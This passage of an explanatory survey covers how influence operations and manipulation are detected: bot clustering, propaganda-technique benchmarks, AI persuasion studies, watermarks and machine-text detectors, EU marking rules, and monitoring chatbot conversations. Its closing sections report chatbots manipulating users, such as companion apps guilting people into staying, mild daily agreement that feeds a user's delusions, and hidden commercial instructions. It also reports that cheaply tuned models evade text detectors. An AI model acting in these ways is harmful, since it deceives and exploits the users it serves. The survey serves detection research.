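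The usual cutoffs make this worse. A rule that keeps the strongest 1% of ties always returns some accounts, and on a day when no operation is running, those will be the most enthusiastic fans and activists in the data. Smith and colleagues use flags partly to address this, by steering the model towards groups that also have suspicious profiles. But a new political movement may well have many recently created accounts that post repetitively, so flags can also steer the model towards people who have just become politically active.

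Pacheco and colleagues recommend inspecting each cluster by hand before drawing conclusions about it, and the deciding evidence often comes from outside the similarity network. For fox8, that evidence included the stolen selfies and the three websites. The sites had been registered within two days of each other with the owner's name hidden, shared an IP address, and urged visitors to install suspicious software.

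## Classifying propaganda and persuasion techniques in text

Most of the detectors described so far analyse how accounts behave and make little use of what they argue. Other detectors analyse only the text, searching it for persuasion techniques, which are recognisable ways of pushing a reader towards a conclusion, such as emotionally loaded language, appeals to fear, or a false dilemma (presenting two options as the only ones when there are more). Because these detectors need no account data, they could in principle catch a politician who misleads people under their own name.

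Researchers usually call this work propaganda detection. A common definition of propaganda, from the Institute for Propaganda Analysis in 1938, is any expression of opinion or action deliberately designed to influence others towards predetermined ends. An honest election campaign also fits this definition, so a program that detects propaganda may flag text that isn't manipulative.

### From a sentence to a score

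*SemEval-2020 Task 11* (Da San Martino, Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues, 2020) describes the competition that gave the task its standard form. SemEval is a series of competitions in which research teams build software for the same language task and test it on the same data. The data for this task were 536 English news articles from 2017 to 2019, in which professional annotators had marked 8,981 passages and labeled each with one of 14 techniques. The teams' programs had to find such passages in a new article and, as a separate job, name the technique in a passage that the annotators had already marked.

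One example article contains the words "stupid and petty". The annotation file lists two passages of loaded language there, from character 83 to 89 ("stupid") and from 94 to 99 ("petty"). Suppose a model marks the whole phrase as one passage, from 83 to 99. The scoring gives partial credit for overlap. Recall is the average share of each annotated passage that the model covered, which is 100%. Precision is the average share of each of the model's passages that the annotators had also marked, which is 11 of 16 characters, or 69%, because "and" and the spaces around it count against the model. The F1 is 0.81. A model that marked only "stupid" would have a precision of 100%, a recall of 50% and an F1 of 0.67. (The formulas printed in the paper have the two denominators the wrong way round, which would allow a precision above 100%.)

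The scoring for naming a technique gives no partial credit. If the correct label for the word "petty" is "loaded language", a model that answers "name calling" gets nothing.

Forty-four teams submitted results. The best F1 for finding passages was 0.52, with a precision of 57% and a recall of 47%, and the best F1 for naming techniques was 0.62. A program that had to do both would score lower than either figure, because it would have to name techniques in passages it had partly got wrong. Scores also varied a lot by technique. The winning system for naming techniques scored 0.77 on loaded language but 0.08 on a category that combined "everyone else is doing it" arguments with comparisons to hated groups. The team that led on the practice articles, with an F1 of 0.53, fell to 0.36 and 25th place on the test articles, even though both sets came from the same news outlets.

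SemEval-2023 Task 3 extended this to more languages. *Multilingual Multifaceted Understanding of Online News* (Piskorski, Stefanovitch and colleagues, 2023) describes its dataset of 1,612 articles in English, French, German, Italian, Polish and Russian, with more than 37,000 marked passages and 23 techniques. The competing programs only had to identify which techniques a paragraph contained. The examples were spread very unevenly. *KInITVeraAI at SemEval-2023 Task 3* (2023), which describes one of the leading systems, reports that some techniques had no examples in some languages.

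### How far annotators agree

These scores measure agreement with human annotators, who often disagree with each other. Piskorski and colleagues used about 40 annotators, all native or near-native speakers, most of whom had annotated news before. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Researchers generally want at least 0.667. The annotators reached 0.342, the better half of them reached 0.415, and the two Italian curators, whose job was to help settle disputes, reached 0.588.

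Piskorski and colleagues argue that the 0.342 reflects the difficulty of the curators' work rather than the quality of the final labels, because annotators and curators discussed and resolved the conflicts afterwards. That is a reasonable defence of the labels' consistency, but a different group of curators might have resolved the same conflicts differently.

The corpus behind the 2020 competition has the same problem. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Propaganda in News Articles* (2019), which introduced it, rules out crowdsourcing because people need so long to learn the techniques. The professional annotators still agreed poorly at first, scoring 0.24 to 0.28 for passages and techniques together, where 1 is perfect, according to *When Agents Persuade* (2026). After they discussed the hard cases with a third person, the scores were 0.39 to 0.74, but these compare each annotator with a final version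 that the annotators had helped to write.

People agree much more when they judge whole articles. *When Agents Persuade* also had annotators judge whether each of 200 articles was propaganda. Their agreement was 0.81 to 0.85 on a different chance-corrected scale, so the comparison is rough. Still, readers seem to recognise a propagandistic article more reliably than the phrases that make it one. They may be responding to something beyond any single phrase, such as the article's overall slant.

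### What language models score

The task is still hard for general-purpose language models. *ProBel* (Kmainasi, Shahroor et al., 2026) tested models on about 5,300 Arabic and English texts, mostly sentences or paragraphs from the news. The simplest question was whether a text used any of the 23 techniques. Given instructions but no examples, GPT-5 had a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for "yes" and "no") of 0.65 in Arabic and 0.66 in English. Gemini 3.1 Pro had 0.67 in English but only 0.51 in Arabic, where a coin flip would have scored 0.50.

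Without training on labelled examples, a different small open-weight model slightly outperformed GPT-5 in each language. Llama 3.1 8B was the best in Arabic but did worse than a coin flip in English, while Qwen2.5 7B was the best in English but did worse than a coin flip in Arabic. After training on labelled examples in both languages, Qwen scored 0.76 in Arabic and 0.74 in English. The trained model's advantage over GPT-5 suggests that much of what it learned was how these annotators applied the definitions, which a more capable model can't infer from the definitions alone.

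Scores generally fell as the task became more specific, from detecting whether a text used any technique to identifying which technique it used and where. *Reasoning for Propaganda Detection via Label-Guided CoT Optimisation* (Afroz, Vardhan and Akhtar, 2026) tested the most specific version on 1,266 Indian news articles labelled for 20 techniques. Its best method asked a model to explain its reasoning before marking passages, and gave it examples of reasoning that had worked on other articles. This method's average F1 across techniques was 0.36, compared with 0.41 for a model trained directly on the labels. On the 2020 competition's corpus, no method in the paper scored above 0.24. The models were mid-sized, so larger ones might do better.

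For comparison, the overlap F1 between pairs of annotators of the Indian articles was 0.63. That figure comes from only 46 passages, which Afroz and colleagues chose partly for their ambiguity, so agreement on typical passages is probably higher.

| Test | Job | Prompted model | Model trained on the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Da San Martino and colleagues | Find passages | – | F1 0.52 |
| Da San Martino and colleagues | Name the technique in a given passage | – | F1 0.62 |
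| Kmainasi and colleagues, English | Decide whether a text uses any technique | Macro-F1 0.68 | Macro-F1 0.74 |
| Kmainasi and colleagues, Arabic | Same | Macro-F1 0.67 | Macro-F1 0.76 |
| Afroz and colleagues, Indian news | Find passages and name techniques | Average F1 0.36 | Average F1 0.41 |
| Afroz and colleagues, 2020 corpus | Same | Average F1 0.23 | Average F1 0.24 |

The kind of error also matters. In *Unmasking Propaganda* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best F1 of the models tested, 0.64. Its recall was 78%, but its precision was 54%, so nearly half of what it flagged was wrong by the annotators' standard. A version of GPT-3.5 trained on labelled examples had higher precision (72%) but lower recall (45%).

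Evidence on transfer to new material is mixed. *A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages* (2026) reports moderate scores for five prompted models, with little difference between languages. Kmainasi and colleagues found that training a model in only one of the two languages they studied could make it worse in the other. A prompted model might therefore be better for monitoring a campaign in a new language, even though trained models score higher on the datasets they were trained for.

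Kath, Badhe and colleagues (2026) note in *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* that running a large reasoning model on every post is often too slow and expensive for a big platform, so platforms tend to save such models for cases that smaller ones can't settle. The results for the small Qwen model suggest that relying on smaller models need not reduce accuracy where labelled examples exist.

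### Tracing a whole campaign

Some newer systems use language models to conduct investigations instead of classifying sentences. *An Agentic Operationalization of DISARM for FIMI Investigation on Social Media* (Tseng, Fernandez Toledano and colleagues, 2026) describes one built for foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI), the European Union's term for state-sponsored influence campaigns. DISARM is a public catalogue of influence operators' actions, such as flooding a channel with comments. Its entries are also called techniques, but they don't describe rhetoric.

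The system uses Claude Opus 4.5, which first summarises a dataset of posts without looking for anything suspicious. It then picks a technique from the catalogue, writes down what the data should look like if someone had used it, and runs database queries to check. It does this 14 times, using earlier results to decide what to try next. Finally, it breaks its findings into single claims, turns each claim into a rule for selecting accounts, and compares those accounts with a list of known operation accounts. A claim passes if the odds of being on the list are at least three times as high for the selected accounts as for the others, and the difference is statistically significant.

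Tseng and colleagues tested the system on a Chinese campaign on X and on Russian bots that commented in Moldovan Telegram channels before the 2025 election. Of 84 claims, 24 passed, and half of the 28 rounds produced at least one passing claim. The whole process took about 35 minutes of model time and cost $11.40.

In the best result on the Chinese data, 97% of the accounts created in August 2018 belonged to the operation, but this is less impressive given that about 80% of all accounts in the dataset did. The Telegram data were more realistic, with known bots making up 2% of accounts. There, the system helped analysts find more than 30 bot-like accounts that an earlier human-led investigation had missed.

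It also missed patterns that people had noticed, including accounts that repeatedly shared the same posts within minutes of each other. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the output can guide analysts but that people still have to decide which accounts are bots. The automatic check on the claims needs a list of known operation accounts, which nobody has at the start of a new campaign. Most of the useful signals were about behaviour, such as when accounts were created and how often comments repeated, so the results give little support for detecting campaigns by their rhetoric.

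### Whether manipulation shows in the wording

Technique classifiers can detect manipulation only if manipulative text is worded differently from honest text, and an example from the 2020 competition gives a reason to doubt that it is. The competition paper's table of propaganda techniques illustrates repetition with a passage from Martin Luther King's "I Have a Dream" speech. King repeated a phrase to move his audience, so a classifier that flagged the passage would be right by the competition's definition, but few people would want a platform to treat the speech as manipulation.

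The European Commission, which publishes the guidelines for the 2023 dataset, says that propaganda techniques also appear in commercials, political speeches and a friend's convincing argument. Kmainasi and colleagues label a text propagandistic if it uses at least one technique, which covers 28% of their English texts and 64% of their Arabic ones. A monitor that applied this rule to political discussion would flag a large share of it.

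Manipulative text can also avoid the obvious techniques. In *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?*, Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues (2026) tested this using persuasive texts written by people, drawn from news articles, diplomats' posts on X and a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. Four language models rewrote each text in several ways, and four models (largely the same ones) judged whether the results were persuasive. The judges had to recognise persuasion regardless of whether a person or a model had written the text.

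Plain paraphrases were about as easy to recognise as the originals. The English F1 rose by about 5% on average when a model was told to make the persuasion stronger, and by about 10% when it wrote freely from a one-sentence summary. F1 fell by about 20% when the model was told to make the persuasion subtler and harder to detect. The pattern was the same in the five other languages tested. Modzelewski and colleagues had annotators check that a sample of the AI-written texts was still persuasive, but they did not measure whether the texts changed readers' minds. The subtle versions may have become less persuasive as they lost the obvious cues.

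*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) measured how much conversations with language models changed people's political opinions. In three experiments covering 707 political issues, 76,977 UK adults discussed an issue with one of 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with statements about the issue from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared their final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

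The models received one of eight instructions at random. One asked the model only to be as persuasive as it could, which shifted opinion by 8.3 points. Asking it to focus on facts and evidence raised the effect to 10.6 points, the largest of the eight. Moral reframing (presenting a position in terms of the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (a technique from door-to-door campaigning) were both less effective than the simple instruction to persuade. Giving the model personal information about the participant added only about 0.4 points.

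The number of checkable factual claims in a conversation explained much of the difference. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The average correlation was 0.76, but with only eight instructions, the plausible range was 0.05 to 0.99. Across all the conditions Hackenburg and colleagues varied, including the model and its training, the number of claims accounted for an estimated 44% of the variation in persuasive effect. They suggested that AI could become more persuasive than even elite human persuaders because it can produce information almost instantly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) has since reported that AI is more persuasive than human experts in written conversations.

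A detector of rhetoric is therefore likely to miss the most effective kind of persuasion in these experiments. The 2023 list of 23 techniques doesn't include giving many relevant facts. The closest technique is probably appeal to authority, which means supporting a claim only with an authority's word. Moral reframing resembles the listed technique of appealing to values, so a classifier might flag this weaker strategy more often than the strongest one. Counting claims instead would be a poor fix, because encyclopedias and careful journalism also contain many of them.

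These experiments are less informative about social media posts. The participants were paid and had agreed to a conversation, and a meme is too short for 25 factual claims. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. Emotional wording may matter more in short posts that people scroll past, where technique classifiers have more to detect.

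### Checking the claims instead

If persuasion works through factual claims, a monitor could check whether they are true. Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o to count the checkable claims in more than 91,000 conversations, and a model with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims from 0 to 100. On a sample of claims, the model's ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. Software can therefore check claims about well-documented UK political issues fairly well, though it would find less information about a recent event or a local dispute.

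Overall, 81% of the claims scored above 50, the researchers' threshold for accuracy. But accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts and evidence, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions, and the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. Training models to choose more persuasive replies reduced accuracy less. Among the open-weight models, it added 2.3 points of persuasion and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points.

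The gap was widest for the combination of model, training and instructions that the researchers estimated to be most persuasive. It shifted opinion by 15.9 points and made about 22 claims per conversation, of which 30% were inaccurate. The average across all conditions was 9.4 points and 5.6 claims, of which 16% were inaccurate. That is roughly 6.6 inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with 0.9 on average, a difference large enough for a claim checker to detect.

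However, the inaccurate claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told a model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims than under the ordinary facts-and-evidence instruction but was no more persuasive. They also found no evidence that conversations with more inaccurate claims were more persuasive when the total number of claims was held constant. An operator who checked every claim before posting it might therefore lose little influence while leaving nothing for a claim checker to flag.

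Inaccuracy is also weak evidence of bad intent. In one of the experiments, more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, although nobody had told it to deceive. People repeat false claims they believe, so a monitor that flagged accounts for inaccuracy would flag many sincere people. Some manipulative text contains no claim to check, such as the question "Can the same be said for the Obama Administration?", which is one of the 2020 competition's examples of casting doubt.

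True but selective content is harder still. Xiong and colleagues treat selective distortion of partly true content as a separate problem from factual accuracy. Suppose burglaries in a city fell in seven of the last ten years and rose in three. A network of accounts that posts correct figures for only those three years could convince people that burglary is out of control, and every post would pass a fact-check.

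Technique classifiers also miss this kind of selection, traditionally called card stacking. Da San Martino and colleagues left it off their list because annotators would have had to compare several sources to recognise it. A model with web search could probably find the seven missing years, but it would then have to judge whether leaving them out was manipulative. An honest candidate's leaflet about burglary might well leave them out too.

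## Recognising machine-written text

Whether a language model wrote a leaflet is a question of fact, even if people disagree about whether the leaflet is manipulative. Software can try to determine this by learning from examples of human and machine writing, testing how predictable the wording is to a language model, or looking for a watermark that the AI company added when its model generated the text.

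### Classifiers and predictability tests

Researchers usually build a trained classifier by further training a small language model on labelled examples of human and machine-written text. It can pick up any regular difference between the two. Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025), in *When Detection Fails*, found that tweets by GPT-4o were longer than human ones, had far more emojis and rarely mentioned other users. But the classifier learns the patterns of the models in its training data, and an operator may use a different model.

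Predictability tests need labelled examples only to set a threshold. A language model gives every possible next word a probability. After "the minister announced a new", it might give "policy" 20% and "trombone" almost nothing. Text generators mostly pick likely words, so a similar model tends to give their output high probabilities. People choose unlikely words more often. The simplest test averages the logarithms of these probabilities over the text. Binoculars, a newer test, compares how improbable the text is under one model with how improbable a second model's predictions are under that same model. This corrects for topics that make any text less predictable. These tests work best with the model that wrote the text, which investigators rarely have.

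### Watermarks and provenance records

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues published the best-known text watermark in 2023. Models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before the model picks each token, a secret rule uses the preceding text to put part of the vocabulary on a green list, and tokens on that list become slightly more likely to be picked. The list changes from token to token, so readers don't notice particular words being overused. Anyone who knows the rule can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens.

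The detector then tests whether the text contains more green tokens than chance would produce. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) gives the formula: z = (G − γm) ÷ √(mγ(1 − γ)), where G is the number of green tokens, m is the length of the text in tokens, and γ is the green list's share of the vocabulary. The numerator is the excess over chance, and the denominator is the typical size of random variation. Suppose the green list covers half the vocabulary and the watermark raises the share of green tokens to 65%.

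| | 30-word post | 600-word essay |
|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 40 | 800 |
| Green tokens expected without a watermark | 20 | 400 |
| Usual random variation | 3.2 | 14.1 |
| Green tokens expected with a watermark | 26 | 520 |
| z | 1.9 | 8.5 |
| Chance of that many green tokens without a watermark | About 1 in 25 | About 1 in 10^17 |

The essay is 20 times as long, so its excess of green tokens is 20 times as large, but random variation grows only with the square root of the length. A platform that checks millions of posts can't act on a result that one in 25 unwatermarked posts would produce by chance. If it required a z of 4, which unwatermarked text exceeds roughly once in 30,000 cases, the short post would need 33 green tokens out of 40, and only about 1% of watermarked posts of that length would have that many.

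A stronger watermark would help, but *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) notes that pushing the model harder towards green tokens degrades the text. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) also points out that a watermark has no room to change the wording when the next word is nearly certain, as in a slogan or a familiar quotation.

A signed provenance record is metadata that states which tool made a file and how people edited it, with a digital signature that reveals tampering. In Massin's *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (2026), Google says it supports both C2PA, an industry standard for such records, and its own watermark, SynthID. These records suit images and video, as long as nobody strips the metadata, but a post that someone copies as plain text cannot carry one.

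### The theoretical limit

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues showed in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) that the difference between human and machine writing limits how well any detector can perform. They measured this difference by total variation, which is 0 if people and the model produce every text equally often and 1 if they never produce the same text. If the total variation is 0.2, the share of machine texts that fit any given description is at most 20 percentage points higher than the share of human texts that fit it.

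The total variation (TV) between human and machine text is the largest gap between the shares of each that fit any one description, including "texts this detector flags". If TV is 0.2, a detector's recall can exceed its false-positive rate by at most 20 percentage points, so a detector that flags 1% of human texts can catch at most 21% of machine texts. The best possible AUC is 0.5 + TV − TV²/2, or 0.68 in this example. Sadasivan and colleagues expected the difference between human and machine text to shrink as models improve.

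Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) that this limit applies to one sample at a time. Unless human and machine writing are identical, a detector can tell them apart given enough samples from the same source. Suppose 60% of machine posts and 40% of human posts end on an upbeat note. A detector that flagged every post with an upbeat ending would wrongly flag 40% of human posts. But if it checked 100 independent posts per account and flagged accounts with more than 50 upbeat endings, it would catch 97% of machine accounts and wrongly flag fewer than 2% of human ones.

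Watermark evidence accumulates in the same way, since twenty 40-token posts contain as many tokens as the essay in the table. Both results are mathematically sound, but detection in practice depends on how much machine and human writing differ and how many posts an investigator can attribute to one author. There are often few such posts, and the personas in Doppelgänger's October wave posted only once each. Mixing human and machine posts in one account also weakens the average.

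### Results on social media posts

In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) tested both levels of detection. They took 73,521 messages by real Reddit and Telegram users in 17 languages and had two open-weight models write replies in each user's place. The models received a description of the user and, in half the conditions, examples of how that user had replied in similar discussions. The researchers trained classifiers on some users, then tested them on other users and on the fox8 botnet, which they had kept out of training.

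| Detector | AUC, single imitation posts | AUC, single fox8 posts | AUC, fox8 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| Fast-DetectGPT, another predictability test | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| OSM-Det, a classifier trained on other social media data | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| Classifier trained on the imitation posts | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.99 |

The account scores are averages over each account's posts. The new classifier reached about 0.97 with only 20 posts per account, much as Chakraborty and colleagues' argument would predict. But fox8 was an early and careless botnet, and Trokhymovych and colleagues warn that detectors which do well on it may struggle with today's bots.

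Longer imitation posts were again easier to detect. The best classifier had an AUC of 0.92 for posts under 50 characters and 0.99 for those over 150, while Binoculars had 0.62 and 0.78. Text was harder to detect when it came from the larger of the two models, or from models that had seen examples of the user's replies. *CrisisFake* (2026), a benchmark of disaster-related posts, warns that the cues detectors rely on in essays and news may be weak or even reversed in short crisis messages.

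Dawkins and colleagues made the task harder by changing the model. They started with 11,000 human tweets on 11 controversial topics, extracted the topic and stance of each, and asked several models to write a tweet expressing the same view. They then tuned the models (briefly trained them further) on up to 2,000 unrelated tweets to teach them Twitter's general style. This cost between 3 cents and $26 per model and took at most three hours.

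People wrote half of the test tweets, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. A classifier trained on text from the same model it had to detect was right 99.9% of the time for ordinary GPT-4o and 71.6% for the most heavily tuned version. Between the same two versions, the accuracy of GPTZero, a commercial detector, fell from 94.5% to 49.4%. People did little better than guessing, at 61% for the ordinary model and 54% for the tuned one.

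In practice a defender won't have the operator's tuned model. A classifier trained on ordinary GPT-4o's tweets was right only 50.5% of the time on tweets from the tuned version. Training on tweets from a version tuned on fewer examples raised accuracy to 69.4%, close to the 71.9% achieved with the exact model's tweets in the same experiment. Dawkins and colleagues conclude that detection isn't feasible if the tuned model is private, because accuracy fell further for some other models and real defenders would know less about the tuning. The GPT-4o result suggests that a defender who can guess the base model and imitate the tuning might still have some success.

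If a detector is right 71.6% of the time on both human and machine posts and its errors are independent, a majority vote over 21 posts from one account would be right about 98% of the time. Pooling posts would not help a detector that is right only 50% of the time.

The two teams disagree about how likely tuning is. Trokhymovych and colleagues left it out partly because they expected its cost to discourage use at scale. They may have been thinking of tuning a model on each impersonated user, which would cost more than the general tuning that Dawkins and colleagues did. The $26 cost of general tuning is unlikely to discourage anyone who already runs hundreds of accounts.

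### Errors against non-native writers

Predictability tests tend to misclassify people's writing as machine-written when it uses simple, common words. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays from the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and on essays by American eighth-graders. The detectors rarely flagged the American essays but on average flagged 61% of the TOEFL ones. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the figure dropped to about 12%, even though a machine had now edited them.

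Later work suggests that careful training can remove detectors' bias against non-native speakers. Jiang, Hao and colleagues (2024) trained detectors on a large, balanced sample of essays for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, and reported near-perfect accuracy with no evidence of this bias. But those detectors judged long essays on known exam questions, so the result is weak evidence about how a detector would treat a two-line comment by someone writing in a third language. The social media studies by Dawkins and colleagues and by Trokhymovych and colleagues don't compare native with non-native writers.

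Accuracy also varies with the language of the post. Trokhymovych and colleagues' best classifier had an AUC of at least 0.93 in 16 languages but only 0.73 in Chinese. A platform that used one threshold worldwide would probably make many more mistakes on Chinese posts.

### Estimating the machine-written share

A detector too unreliable to judge a single post can still help estimate how much of a platform's text is machine-written. Suppose a detector catches 70% of machine-written posts, wrongly flags 20% of human ones, and flags 30% of a sample of 100,000 posts. If humans had written every post, it would have flagged about 20%. Each percentage point of machine-written posts raises the flagged share by half a point, because the detector flags 70% of those posts instead of 20%. The extra 10 points therefore imply that 20% of the posts are machine-written.

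Of the 30,000 flagged posts, 14,000 would be machine-written and 16,000 human-written, so most of the flags would be wrong. The estimate of the total would still be right, because the overall number of errors is predictable and can be subtracted. With this many posts, random variation shifts the estimate by less than a percentage point.

The estimate is much more sensitive to mistakes about the detector's error rates. If the detector really flagged 25% of human posts, the same count would imply a machine-written share of only 11%. Prevalence estimates generally have this weakness, and it is worst when the true share is small. Researchers can reduce the problem by measuring false positives on posts written on the same platform before ChatGPT was released, although human writing has changed since then.

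Researchers can estimate how much of a large collection of text is AI-written without judging each document. Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, compared how often words such as "commendable" appeared in human and AI-written peer reviews, then calculated which mixture of the two would best match the word frequencies in all of a conference's reviews. They estimated that language models had written or substantially modified 6.5% to 16.9% of the text of reviews at several AI conferences. Human reviewers may also use "commendable", so the word is weak evidence that any one review is AI-written.

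*Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied the detector OSM-Det to social media posts from January 2022 to October 2024. The share it attributed to AI rose from about 2% to 37% on Medium and from about 2% to 39% on Quora, but only from 1.3% to 2.5% on Reddit. The starting figures predate ChatGPT, so they are probably mostly false positives, but the increases on Medium and Quora are far too large for false positives to explain.

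The low Reddit figure is less reliable. Texts on Medium and Quora tend to be longer, and detectors work better on longer texts. OSM-Det also did little better than guessing on the single imitation posts from Trokhymovych and colleagues, some of which imitated Reddit users. Some of the gap between platforms may therefore reflect differences in how well the detector works on each. All of these figures are two years old, and the machine-written share has probably risen since.

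### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Detection would be easier if AI companies marked everything their models wrote. Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable way. According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, this duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026 and to systems already on the market since 2 December 2026. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker.

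Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code, which about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, according to the European Commission. CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the provider signatories. Companies that don't sign must still mark their output and show that their own method is adequate.

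The code exempts most social media posts. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) reports that signatories must watermark free-form text only if it is longer than 200 tokens, or about 150 words. An early draft, published in Diritto Bancario's *Prima bozza del Codice di condotta sulla trasparenza* (2025), noted that marking very short texts would make them worse. Watermarks are also harder to detect in short texts. With the invented watermark from the table, a 200-token text would have an expected z of 4.2, just above the strict threshold, and shorter texts would mostly fall below it.

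Checking for marks is also still awkward. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors work together, so that a fact-checker won't have to try each company's tool in turn. The law firm PLMJ says the code treats watermark detection in free-form text as less reliable and gives only specialists access to it. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *欧盟AI法案内容标记义务12月2日生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026) that the EU was still drafting common technical standards when the December deadline arrived.

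Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can leave out the green-list watermark, because separate software adds it by adjusting the probabilities after the model has calculated them. JD Supra's *EU AI Act* reports that the first draft of the code of practice suggested training marks into the weights of open models, but Freshfields reports that the final version softened the requirements for model-level marking. Even a mark in the weights might not survive the cheap tuning that Dawkins and colleagues used. The operators behind the September 2026 campaigns could have run their freely available models without any watermark, whatever the law required of providers.

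A missing mark is therefore no evidence that a person wrote a text. Finding a mark is good evidence that a machine did, but most people whose text carries one will have had no reason to remove it.

### What authorship does not show

Most machine-written text has nothing to do with influence operations. Suppose 20% of posts on a platform are machine-written, and one post in 1,000 comes from an operation that uses AI to write all its posts. A perfect detector of machine authorship would flag 200 of every 1,000 posts, and only one of those would come from the operation. It would also miss any operation that pays people to write its posts.

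A text can be partly the work of a machine. *CrisisFake* describes a detector called HERO that separates human-written, machine-generated, machine-polished and machine-translated text. Someone who drafts a complaint in Polish and has a model translate it into English is still its author. Badly trained detectors may also flag such people when they write in a second language without help.

Machine authorship is more informative when it contradicts what an account claims. Dawkins and colleagues were mainly concerned with astroturfing, which means faking widespread public support. The posts need not contain anything false, because the deception is in pretending that many people wrote them. If 300 accounts claim to be unconnected local residents but a single model wrote all their posts, that is evidence against the claim, though real residents who polished their comments with the same chatbot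 could produce a similar pattern. Trokhymovych and colleagues say that platforms should not use their detector to ban accounts automatically and that a person should review each case before anyone is punished.

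## Detecting manipulation in conversations with AI systems

People chatting with ChatGPT or Claude already know that an AI is writing, so the monitor's task is to detect whether the system is manipulating them. It might do so because a company told it to promote a product, or because its training rewarded it for pleasing users, in which case it may manipulate them without anyone having intended it. Customers who use a chatbot to write propaganda aimed at other people are a separate problem. Social platforms can't detect manipulation of the chatbot's user because the conversation never appears on them. The AI company can read the conversation, and so could a program on the user's own device.

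### What a single message leaves out

Some manipulation is visible in a single reply. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) tested apps whose chatbots act as a friend or partner. GPT-4o played the user, chatted for four exchanges and then said goodbye, and two of the researchers judged whether the app's answer was manipulative. The tactics include telling users that they are leaving too soon, hinting at a reward for staying, and ignoring the goodbye. A detector could catch these from the farewell and the reply alone.

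Other cases develop over days. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) uses a script of daily prompts from a user who is growing suspicious of algorithms. On day 14, the user asks whether most people realise that their digital interactions may subtly shape their beliefs, and "probably not" would be a fair answer. On day 15, the user says a friend became defensive in an argument and asks whether this could mean the friend is being manipulated without knowing it. By day 16, the user wonders whether algorithms explain why whole workplaces and communities think alike. A chatbot that mildly agreed each day might never write an alarming sentence, but it would have helped the user treat ordinary disagreement as proof of manipulation.

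Whether a reply is manipulative can also depend on something outside the dialogue. Suppose someone asks whether to start investing, and the chatbot recommends putting in more money. That may be ordinary advice, or it may be manipulation by a chatbot whose operator has secretly told it to sell high-risk products. The operator's standing instructions, called the system prompt, would help show which it is, but users normally can't see them. Smith, Eslami and colleagues point out in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) that hidden incentives can also come from a model's training, in which case there may be no instruction to find.

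To recognise successful manipulation, a detector also needs information about what the person believed beforehand. If a user ends a conversation convinced that paid mental health apps work better than free practices, the chatbot may have persuaded them, or they may have already held that view. Researchers can ask people to rate their beliefs before and after a chat, but an AI company reading ordinary transcripts usually has to guess what users believed at the start.

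### Labelled dialogues and AI judges

*MentalManip* (Wang, Yang et al., 2024) introduced one of the first datasets for detecting manipulation in conversation. It contains 4,000 film dialogues, labelled for 11 manipulation techniques and five vulnerabilities they exploit. Language models of the time performed poorly on it, and further training on existing data about mental health and toxic language did not solve the problem.

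Film dialogue may be a poor substitute for real conversation, because films follow familiar tropes. *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025) therefore introduced a set of dialogues from reality television, in which several people talk at once. *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection* (2025) collected 5,000 dialogues from web videos, including their hesitations, interruptions and unfinished sentences. In both datasets, however, people are manipulating other people. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem et al., 2026) compares datasets and lists one about manipulative chatbots, ChatbotManip, but a language model generated its 553 dialogues.

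Newer studies often use an AI judge, a language model that labels conversations according to written definitions. Researchers usually check its labels against people's, though people don't always agree with each other. Most of these studies measure agreement with kappa, which, like Krippendorff's alpha, is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect.

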